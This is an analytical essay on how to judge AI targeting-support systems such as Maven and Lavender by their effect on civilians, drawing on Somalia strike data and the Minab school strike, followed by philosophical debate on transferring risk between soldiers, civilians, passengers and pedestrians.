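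## Judging targeting systems: soldiers, targets and civilians

Road crashes leave police reports and insurance claims that outsiders can check. After an air strike, the army that carried it out usually has the fullest records, and the people who could correct them may be dead or live where investigators can't go. Armies also measure things like how accurately their software identifies objects and how quickly it produces a list of targets. People who praise a targeting system usually cite these figures, but most of them are little help in judging the risk to civilians.

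### What the software does

An AI *decision-support system* for targeting helps people choose what to attack, but doesn't fire the weapon. The software searches data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted messages for possible targets. It may pick out vehicles in drone footage, score people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, or match buildings against a database of military sites. An analyst then checks each candidate, somebody estimates how many civilians a strike would kill, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. Afterwards the army may assess what it hit.

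The main American programme is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes its two main parts. Contractors trained a set of algorithms on drone images and video to detect objects, and a single display combines all the incoming data. That display is now the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Israel's two best-known systems are the Gospel, which marks buildings, and Lavender, which marks people.

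Shabibi also recounts an early case in which one detection affected several parties. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

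The software succeeded at detection. This may also have seemed to make the soldiers safer, since an unknown vehicle near a raid could be carrying fighters. But if Barakat's account is right, three civilians would have been safer if the software had missed them too.

### Whose risk each measure covers

| Measure | What it records | Whose risk it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification accuracy | Share of marked people or objects that the software labelled correctly | People it wrongly marks as targets |
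| Speed | Time needed to produce or approve a target | Nobody's directly, though soldiers under fire may benefit |
| Number of targets | Candidates produced per day | Nobody's |
| Own casualties | The army's soldiers killed or wounded | Those soldiers |
| Predicted civilian deaths | An estimate made before the strike | Civilians whom the army expects to be near the target |

Faster targeting can protect soldiers if the target is a rocket launcher that is firing at them, but it protects civilians only if analysts use the time saved to check targets. The number of targets is closer to a measure of exposure, like miles driven, because each additional strike is another chance to kill the wrong person.

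Of the five, only own casualties counts people who actually died, but what it shows depends on the baseline. Suppose that 100 ground raids would cost the lives of 2 soldiers and 10 civilians, and that 100 air strikes on the same targets would kill no soldiers and 30 civilians. An army that used software to replace the raids with strikes could truthfully report a complete end to its own losses, while the risk to civilians tripled. (Whether soldiers should accept more danger to spare civilians is an ethical question for the next section.)

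Allied troops can be left out of the figures because they are neither American casualties nor civilians. An American strike in Somalia in September 2016, whose survivors appear in the Airwars photograph at the top of Shabibi's article, killed up to 22 friendly soldiers.

To judge the effect on civilians, an analyst needs the number who actually died and a denominator. Deaths per strike measures how carefully an army strikes, while deaths per resident, like crashes per resident in a city with robotaxis, also depends on how often it strikes.

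### Lavender's reported accuracy

The most widely quoted accuracy figure for a targeting system comes from Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation of Lavender for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two outlets based in Israel. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the army approved it for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were correct. Early in the war, they said, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member it targeted.

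If the 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. This counts people marked rather than killed, because nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. The figure also depends on how membership is defined. +972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, describes the criteria as lax even before allowing for the 10% error. A looser definition can raise the reported accuracy without making anybody safer, because some people who would have counted as mistakes then count as correct.

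Accuracy also ignores everyone else in the building. A child who dies in a strike on a correctly identified fighter doesn't lower it at all. Write *e* for the share of targets who are really civilians and *b* for the average number of bystanders killed per strike. If every strike kills its target, the number of civilians killed per strike is

*e* + *b*

Suppose *e* is 0.1, as the officers reported, and *b* is 2, an invented figure. Each strike then kills 2.1 civilians on average. Perfect identification would reduce that by about 5%, to 2.0, while halving the number of bystanders killed would reduce it by almost half, to 1.1.

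*b* depends in large part on how the army acts on Lavender's identifications, not just on how accurate they are. According to +972 Magazine, the army used a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" to attack people in their homes, and dropped unguided bombs on targets it considered too unimportant for expensive ones. The magazine also reported that officers spent as little as 20 seconds approving a strike, often checking only that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man with no connection to either group.

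The allowance of 15 or 20 civilians was a ceiling on the deaths that officers could accept in advance, though it is sometimes mistaken for a death rate. If the army had attacked all 37,000 people and every strike had reached the ceiling, between 555,000 and 740,000 civilians would have died, a quarter to a third of Gaza's population. When the follow-up appeared in April 2024, about 34,000 Palestinians had been killed in total, including fighters and people who died in attacks unrelated to Lavender. The ceiling is still important evidence of how much danger to bystanders the army was reportedly willing to accept, but not of how many died.

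Even the ceiling depends on the accuracy of the prediction that officers compare with it. Abraham's sources said that software estimated how many people were in a house from the number who normally lived there and the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. That estimate may be right on average, but families tend to leave together, so half the houses could hold ten people and half none. With a ceiling of five, every house would pass. An army that waits for a man to come home will also hit houses whose families stayed more often than houses whose families left.

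The officers also said that, to save time, the army had stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior targets, so they didn't know how many civilians had died, or even whether the target was dead.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told reporters that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must verify each target independently and that officers assess every strike for proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

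Readers can't settle the matter from the testimony alone. Six officers giving similar accounts are much better evidence than one, but they may have worked in the same few units, and people who speak to journalists are probably more troubled by what they saw than those who don't. Nobody outside the military can check the sample behind the 90%, and the denials are also hard to check. Both sides describe a database whose results people must approve, but they disagree about how much checking took place. Whichever account is right, the 90% figure doesn't show that civilians in Gaza were safer, because it leaves out bystanders.

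### Somalia before and after Maven

An analysis of American strikes in Somalia comes closer to measuring the effect on civilians. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that the military brought Maven to an airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the strikes Airwars recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The analysis also appeared in The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row and the changes in this table are calculated from those figures.

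| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |
| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and about 19 came from more deaths per strike.

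The increase per strike is much less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk hadn't changed, a difference at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance, but the army decides how often it strikes, and it had other reasons to strike more often.

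In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. They could target only those suspected members of the armed group al-Shabab whom they judged a threat to the United States, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The new directive allowed them to kill anyone they considered a member, with less coordination between the military and intelligence agencies. Donald Bolduc, who then commanded American special operations in Africa, said the change led to strikes that the military wouldn't have carried out before.

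Looser rules would likely produce both changes in the table, because they permit more strikes and riskier ones. The pace of strikes had already risen before Maven could have had much effect. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archived article by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times as many as in the year before. Maven arrived nearly eleven months into that year. Bot Mutiny lists two further changes that Shabibi mentions: officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

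The first of Shabibi's two periods includes the rule change, so it mixes 15 months of strict rules with nine months of loose ones. A fairer test would compare only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived. Airwars' records by date would allow this, but it wouldn't settle much, because the whole two-year period had only about nine strikes that harmed civilians and the last nine months can't have had more.

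It is also unclear how much officers relied on Maven at the time. Manson writes that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because contractors had trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Software this inaccurate could have caused mistakes if analysts trusted it, or made little difference if they didn't.

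Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and accepts that nobody can establish its role while the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI. The figures are some evidence against a large benefit. If Maven had halved civilian deaths per strike, the other changes would have had to multiply them by about 2.6 to produce the observed increase. That might have happened, because the rules before and after March 2017 were very different. When asked about the findings, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures in its published reply.

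### Who counts as a civilian, and who investigates

The official casualty figures would not have helped Shabibi. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that US Africa Command, which runs the American campaign in Somalia, had by then acknowledged two civilian deaths there since 2007. Airwars put the number between 71 and 139. Both acknowledged deaths came from one strike in April 2018, so the official figures would show none before Maven and two after it. Even Airwars's lowest estimate is more than 35 times the official count, a much larger difference than any change Shabibi found.

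The gap between outside and official counts of civilian deaths has since narrowed in proportion but not in absolute terms. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths, while the US military has confirmed five. If weaker reports are included, the alleged deaths number 244 to 407.

Part of the disagreement is about who is a civilian. According to Bolduc, the military considered any man of fighting age a legitimate target if he was with suspected al-Shabab members in an area it classed as supportive of the group. Under this definition, the civilians most likely to go uncounted are men, such as a farmer killed while giving a suspected member a lift. Africa Command first said the April 2018 strike had killed five "terrorists", then admitted a year later that two of them were a woman and a child. Airwars notes that two of the men were allegedly civilians too.

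The counts also differ because the two organisations investigate differently. Africa Command assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses, according to The Intercept's report on a study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School. The command said it lacked access to areas held by al-Shabab but could assess reports by other means. The same researchers looked at 228 American investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Investigators visited the site in 16% of these cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%.

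Airwars works mainly from a distance. It collects local news, social media posts, photographs and official statements, and rates a case "fair" if at least two credible sources report civilian harm and US forces probably carried out a strike nearby. This method finds victims the military misses, such as a 17-year-old girl whose death in February 2020 was reported online by a Somali journalist in her family. But local outlets may sympathise with al-Shabab or repeat each other, and because several forces operate in Somalia, it can be hard to tell which one caused the harm. General Stephen Townsend, who later led Africa Command, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' assertions were often "unsupported by fact".

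Amnesty International's researchers interviewed witnesses and medical staff, and used satellite images and photographs. They documented 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, but Africa Command called their conclusions incorrect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The command maintained then that it had killed no civilians in Somalia. Weeks later, after an internal review, it admitted two civilian deaths from April 2018 (PRI, 2019). That doesn't prove Amnesty right about the five strikes, but it shows that an official count of zero could mean that nobody had found the victims.

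It can also be hard to establish who carried out an attack. In November 2025, at least 21 people reportedly died near the farming town of Jamaame, and sources disagreed about who was responsible, according to Airwars' *Somali Military Forces*. *Somali Civilian Deaths Intensify Scrutiny of US Operations* (2026) reports that a later Guardian investigation attributed the deaths of at least 12 civilians there, eight of them children, to an American drone strike. The US military confirmed strikes in the area but not the casualties.

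Airwars' count is probably much closer to the truth than Africa Command's, because the official method could hardly have found most of the victims. But the Airwars count is less reliable for comparing periods. If the heavier bombing after 2017 drew more journalists and online posts, a larger share of deaths would have been reported, and harm per strike would appear to have risen even if it hadn't.

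### How AI could protect civilians

The main argument for using AI to protect civilians is that many of them die because somebody overlooked available information. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski made this case in 2022 for CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the American government. Drawing on a review of over 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, CNA distinguishes two main ways it happens. Soldiers either mistake civilians for fighters or attack a real target without realising that civilians are nearby.

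The proposed uses of AI address these causes. Software could monitor the edges of a drone's picture and warn the crew if somebody walks towards the target. It could compare the latest images with those used to estimate civilian deaths, and raise an alarm if the scene has changed. It could also detect when a crew has lost track of one vehicle and begun following another, or recognise a protected symbol, such as a red cross on a roof.

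These proposals are sensible, and each would benefit people whom identification accuracy leaves out. The review shows how past mistakes happened, but it doesn't show how many an alarm would have prevented. Suppose civilians go unnoticed at 20 of 1,000 planned strikes, and the software detects 80% of these cases but also raises a false alarm at 5% of the other strikes. It would give 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Officers might begin to ignore the warnings if three in four were wrong, especially if each one delayed a strike. A useful trial would therefore have to record how often officers changed their plans, as well as how often the software was right.

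Public evidence of such trials is scarce. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that called for measures including real-time maps of where civilians were, but Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. The clearest example of a tool built since is an AI assistant that the Pentagon's civilian protection center has developed to speed up its assessments, not to warn drone crews before they fire.

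The public test results measure how well Maven identifies objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Today's software may well do better, but even a perfect score on that test wouldn't show whether it detects a family walking into the picture, because a system can recognise every tank and still miss the people beside it.

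### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Other counts are higher, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent. The exact number is disputed, but so many of the victims were young children that nobody can reclassify most of the dead as fighters.

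The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, in which a wall between the school and the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images also showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

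People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then listed the school among its recommended targets for the first day. They said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' summary. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to American reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

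Other sources blame people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Consortium News, 2026) recounts that two of CNN's sources said senior commanders ignored warnings because they didn't want to delay the target lists. Intelligence officers were also supposed to check old data against newer imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (Oman Observer).

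These accounts are more consistent than the headlines suggest. On the available evidence, the software passed on a bad record and people failed to check it. Nobody has reported that Maven misclassified an image of a school as a naval base, or that it ordered the attack. According to Particle News, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but that humans approved the strike.

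The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Oman Observer reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets. Neither account shows that Claude selected the school.

It is also uncertain whether the school would have survived without AI. Human planners working from the same database could have made the same mistake. But lists of proposed targets that took hours to prepare in earlier conflicts took minutes with Maven, and someone with hours might have looked at a recent photograph. Investigators would have to compare how often the older process and the new one let through targets based on outdated information. They would need to include the people in each process, just as Tesla's collision rates measure its software and the driver together.

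The Pentagon hasn't published the findings that might help. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Cooper in May saying the investigation was "coming to an end". EconoTimes reports that the findings still had no release date in late October, and that officials reportedly planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

Minab also shows a flaw in how an army might score accuracy. If testers check a system's targets against the military's own database, the school counts as a correct identification, because the database listed it as a military site. Even if they found the mistake, it would count as one error, the same as wrongly targeting an empty shed. A list of 1,000 targets with no other mistakes would be 99.9% accurate, even though 157 people died because of that error.

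CNA's proposals are relevant because software that compared old records with new images might have detected the painted walls and the football pitch. The strike is evidence for using AI in this way, as well as evidence against another use of it. But somebody has to be responsible for building that check and acting on its warnings, and some officers apparently assumed it already existed.

### Fewer investigators, fewer recorded deaths

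The Pentagon had reduced the staff whose job was to prevent and investigate such mistakes. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, established in 2023, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The center also scrapped a database of civilian harm. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the one in Minab.

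In *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, Schwartz cites an NPR report that Central Command had only one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties when the war began. If there were 1,000 targets on the first day, one person working for 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the attack. More staff might still have missed the error, but they would have made a proper check possible.

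The cuts also make it harder to judge Maven. Like the rule change in Somalia, they coincided with the wider use of AI, so a rise in civilian deaths could come from the software, the missing staff or both. A fall in recorded deaths would also be hard to interpret, because fewer people are looking for them. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon decided in 2026 to make the Maven Smart System a permanent programme across the military.

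Official figures could fall while more civilians die. Suppose American strikes kill 100 civilians in one year and investigators confirm half of those deaths, so the official count is 50. The next year the strikes kill 150, but a smaller staff confirms only a fifth, so the count drops to 30. Recorded deaths have fallen by 40% although actual deaths have risen by 50%. An army that had introduced new software between the two years could present the drop in recorded deaths as evidence of the software's success.

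Outsiders now have even less data on strikes in Somalia. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). It still announces the number of strikes, which reached 104 by the end of November 2026, compared with 63 in all of 2019. An analyst calculating deaths per strike would therefore have the command's count of strikes but not its estimate of deaths.

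Official counting of civilian deaths continues in some places. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report, required by Congress, in which the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. That is 28 times as many as the Pentagon has confirmed for the whole campaign in Somalia. The Yemen case shows that the military can recognise large losses when somebody investigates and the law requires a report.

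To compare strikes with and without AI, analysts would need a record of whether software proposed each target, which rules applied, how many civilian deaths the planners expected and how many an investigation later found. The military already knows the first three for most of its strikes, or could easily record them. It could share them in confidence with independent investigators without revealing to an enemy how it finds its targets. Establishing how many civilians died requires people who can interview witnesses and visit the site, or at least work with those who can.

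## Deciding how much risk one party may bear for another

Even if an army knew exactly how many people its targeting software saves and kills, it would still have to decide how much danger to civilians it may accept to protect its soldiers. A carmaker faces a similar decision about passengers and pedestrians. Death counts can show that risk has moved from one group to another, but not whether that is acceptable.

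Philosophers and lawyers have worked out the military version of this question in most detail. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, imagines soldiers attacking a city where enemy fighters hide among civilians. In *close engagement*, the soldiers go from house to house and hold their fire when innocent people are present, except in clear self-defence. In *distant engagement*, they shell or bomb the buildings from a safe distance and kill more of the civilians inside. Luban warns against forgetting that the army could also withdraw or go around a building.

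### Two descriptions of one choice

Describing distant engagement as "offloading risk" onto civilians makes soldiers sound like cowards, while describing close engagement as "braving extra risk" makes them sound like heroes. Luban points out that an army that fights at all has to do one or the other, so on these descriptions soldiers could never simply do their duty. Each phrase assumes that the other kind of engagement is the normal standard, but people disagree about which one is.

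The wording of a safety claim can imply a baseline in the same way. In the earlier invented comparison, replacing 100 raids with air strikes cut soldiers' deaths from 2 to 0 and raised civilian deaths from 10 to 30. An army that makes this switch can announce that it has eliminated deaths among its soldiers, and one that switches back can announce that it has cut civilian deaths by two-thirds. Both announcements would be true, but each makes the option the army has just given up look normal. A carmaker can likewise describe the same steering rule as protecting passengers or as denying pedestrians some protection. Readers can avoid being misled if they have both parties' figures under both options.

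The philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin object even to the phrase "imposing risk" when soldiers are fighting terrorists in a populated area. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), they argue that using it blames the soldiers for a danger the terrorists created by fighting among civilians.

### Whether nationality matters

In 2005, Kasher and Yadlin ranked the people an army should protect. In Luban's summary, a state's own civilians come first, then its soldiers, then civilians in places it doesn't effectively control. Kasher and Yadlin argued that the state has a duty to protect a soldier, who is "a citizen in uniform" and often a conscript.

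Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that the only distinction that matters is between people who fight and people who don't. They asked readers to imagine that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has captured a kibbutz in northern Israel and that the Israeli army has to retake it. Sloane (2014), in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, sets out their four cases:

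1. The hostages are Israeli citizens.
2. They are foreign volunteers who support Israel.
3. They are foreigners who came to protest against Israeli policy.
4. The Israelis have left, and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields.

Most people would expect soldiers to take some risks for the Israeli hostages. It seems arbitrary to take fewer for the volunteers because of their passports, or fewer for the protesters because of their opinions. The villagers are also foreigners who may dislike Israel, so Margalit and Walzer conclude that soldiers owe the same care in all four cases.

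In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin denied holding that "our" soldiers simply take precedence over "their" civilians. They said the kibbutz was a bad test because it lies in Israel, where the state has effective control and owes protection to everyone. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army in control of a place doesn't need to attack it. Their reply successfully answers the objection to the kibbutz cases, but Kasher and Yadlin have another argument that doesn't depend on those cases.

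A soldier may ask the state what justifies the danger of a mission. Kasher and Yadlin accept that defending citizens can justify the ordinary dangers of battle. But they think the state needs a further reason to add danger solely to protect terrorists' neighbours, and they don't think anyone has given one. They reject the charge that they want "zero risk", because soldiers fighting on the ground are in danger anyway. They also want armies to warn civilians, and cite more than 150,000 phone calls Israel made during its 2008–09 operation in Gaza. Once most civilians have left, Kasher and Yadlin think it is excessive to make soldiers take extra risk to sort fighters from those who remain.

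Margalit and Walzer reply that some of the people who stay are old or sick, or caring for someone who is. An army that wants to spare them has to find out whether they are still there, which usually puts soldiers in danger.

Luban reaches Margalit and Walzer's conclusion by separating two duties. An army has a special duty to protect its own people from the enemy's violence, but it owes all innocent people the same duty not to harm them with its own violence. Similarly, a driver abroad may not drive less carefully because the pedestrians are foreigners. Soldiers may still take heroic risks for their compatriots that they wouldn't take for strangers. Luban claims only that the minimum level of care must be the same for both.

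One objection is that soldiers' lives matter more because the army needs them to win. Luban calls this double counting. A soldier's life already counts as much as a civilian's, and an army that treats soldiers as military assets may also order them into danger. An army that gives soldiers extra weight for the lives they may save later would have to do the same for a surgeon or a mother among the civilians.

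Sloane has three objections to Margalit and Walzer's guideline. It would require little of a government that cares little about its own civilians, such as North Korea's. It conflicts with the common view that states may favour their own people to some extent. And no army has ever followed it. NATO, for example, fought from the air in Kosovo in 1999 and avoided sending in ground troops.

The North Korean case is a serious problem for any rule based solely on how an army treats its own people, so the guideline also needs an absolute minimum. Luban's distinction between a minimum and heroism answers much of the second objection. The third objection shows that the guideline describes existing law poorly, but not that it is wrong as ethics. On nationality, Luban has the better argument when the danger comes from the army's own fire. But Kasher and Yadlin are right that "some risk" is too vague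 an instruction for a soldier whose life depends on it.

### An exchange rate for risk

Luban makes the question more precise with a *risk transfer ratio*. If an army chooses distant over close engagement, the ratio is the extra risk to civilians divided by the risk that soldiers avoid. For the invented raids and strikes it is

(30 − 10) / (2 − 0) = 10

so ten more civilians die for each soldier saved.

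Luban's main example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although this gave any Germans a chance to shoot. Luban supposes that if there were Germans inside, a warning would give Richards a 50% chance of injury, and that civilians would certainly be hurt without one. The ratio of the civilians' risk to Richards's is 1 / 0.5, or 2. But if only one in ten occupied cellars contains Germans, the risk to Richards falls to 5% and the ratio rises to 20.

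That figure compares Richards with one civilian who is definitely in the cellar. Across many cellars, nine in ten of which contain civilians, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 if each occupied cellar held one civilian, and 90 if each held five. Anyone who quotes such a ratio therefore has to say whether it compares individuals or total harm.

The size of the risk matters too. Luban thinks that giving a warning would go beyond Richards' duty if it carried a 50% chance of injury, but that a 5% chance may be reasonable to ask. If every life has equal worth, the simplest rule is that the ratio may not exceed one. Luban thinks soldiers should often keep it below one, because accepting danger is part of their profession and their own weapons create the threat to civilians. How far below depends on combat conditions, and Luban doesn't give a number.

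The sociologist Martin Shaw uses the term *risk-transfer war* for campaigns in which Western armies keep their own losses very low. *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004) describes how these armies rely on air power and long-range weapons and leave much of the ground fighting to local allies. Civilians still die in repeated "small massacres" that nobody specifically intends but that planners expect. Shaw estimates that the enemy killed 250 Western soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War, while Western forces directly killed 3,500 civilians. His figures for Kosovo are no soldiers and 500 civilians, though Luban puts the civilian deaths there above a thousand.

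These figures show a very unequal burden, but they don't show how many civilians died because armies protected their soldiers. Levy, in *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, warns that the ratio of deaths can also change with the mission or the enemy's strength. For example, American forces attacked the Iraqi city of Fallujah twice in 2004 and killed more civilians the second time, despite starting with stricter rules. To measure a transfer of risk, an analyst must estimate how many civilians would have died if the soldiers had accepted more danger.

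### What the law of war requires

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Armies may never target civilians and must take constant care to spare them. They must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics with a view to minimising civilian harm, and give warning unless circumstances don't permit it. Even after taking these precautions, they must respect proportionality, which bans harm that is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage".

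The treaty doesn't define "feasible" or "excessive", or specify how much danger soldiers must accept. Some governments wanted "feasible" to allow for anything relevant to the success of military operations. The Red Cross commentary on the treaty describes that reading as too broad, because armies could use it to justify neglecting their duties to civilians.

Luban agrees with Kasher and Yadlin that an army may count its soldiers' safety as part of the military advantage, but they disagree about how much it should count. Luban reads the rule as forbidding a risk transfer ratio above one, but the treaty contains no such number. Sloane doubts that any formula could replace a commander's judgement. The law is clearer about nationality, since it does not distinguish between civilians on that basis.

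Criminal law is more lenient. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers only attacks whose civilian harm is "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" advantage. An acquittal therefore doesn't show that an attack met the ordinary standard.

An army that uses software to predict civilian deaths has the same duties as any other. If the prediction is below a fixed ceiling, the commander must still consider whether a smaller bomb, a later strike or checking the building again would save more people. Kasher and Yadlin agree that an army must try to reduce civilian harm even when a strike is already proportionate.

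### Three rules for a passenger and a pedestrian

The same disagreements arise on ordinary roads. Suppose a driverless car with one passenger approaches a pedestrian at the edge of the road. It can hold its lane and pass close by, or brake and move over towards an empty parked truck. The numbers below are in invented units of risk.

| | Passenger | Pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the lane | 1 | 5 | 6 |
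| Move over | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the software *adds up all harm*, it holds the lane, because the total is 6 for holding the lane and 8 for moving over. Like any net figure, this total suits people who are passengers as often as pedestrians better than it suits people who never ride in such cars. The pedestrian's position also weakens as the car fills up. With four passengers, each facing the risks in the table, the totals are 9 for holding the lane and 20 for moving over.

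If the software *protects the worst-off*, it moves over, because the highest individual risk falls from 5 to 4. This rule usually favours people who are not protected by a car body. But it can greatly increase the total risk for a very small gain. For example, it would raise the risk of each of a thousand passengers from 1 to 3 to lower one pedestrian's from 5 to 4. The result also depends on how one identifies the worst-off person. A cycle courier may face the most danger over a year without being the person most at risk in a particular manoeuvre.

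The third rule gives *more weight to people who didn't consent or don't benefit*. The passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, while the pedestrian may have gained nothing. If the pedestrian's risk counts *k* times as much, the weighted totals are 1 + 5*k* for holding the lane and 4 + 4*k* for moving over, so the software moves over only if *k* is greater than 3. Nobody has a good way to choose *k*. Consent is also hard to establish, since a passenger who is a small child didn't choose the ride, and the pedestrian may order a taxi an hour later.

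In war, this rule strongly favours civilians near a target, who typically neither agreed to the danger nor benefit from the attack. It also gives some support to Kasher and Yadlin, because conscripts didn't agree to the danger either. Kasher and Yadlin accept that a state might have a weaker duty to volunteers, but deny that volunteering entitles the state to expose them to any danger it likes.

The car could hold its lane under Luban's simplest test, since this would add one unit of risk for the pedestrian and spare the passenger three. But that test doesn't account for who created the danger. Luban notes that few people object when somebody buys a large car for safety, despite the risk to others. But somebody who transports dangerous chemicals should accept risk to protect bystanders if something goes wrong. Luban thinks soldiers are more like the person with the chemicals. A driverless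 taxi could resemble either case, depending on whether one regards it as ordinary traffic or a new hazard that a company has put on the street.

### What surveys find

One way to choose weights is to ask people, but their answers depend on the position from which they judge. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian.

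People answered differently when asked about buying a car. Participants in another survey imagined riding with a family member and rated their likelihood of buying a car from 0 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without a government rule requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

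Self-interest can produce such weights. Suppose 10% of somebody's encounters with these cars are on foot and 90% are as a passenger. If purely self-interested, that person would give passenger risk nine times the weight of pedestrian risk. In the example with the truck, their average risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 if cars hold their lane and 4 if they move over. For somebody with the opposite mixture, the averages are 4.6 and 4. People gain from cars moving over only if more than 75% of their encounters are on foot, so a company that surveyed only its customers would probably hear that its cars should hold their lane.

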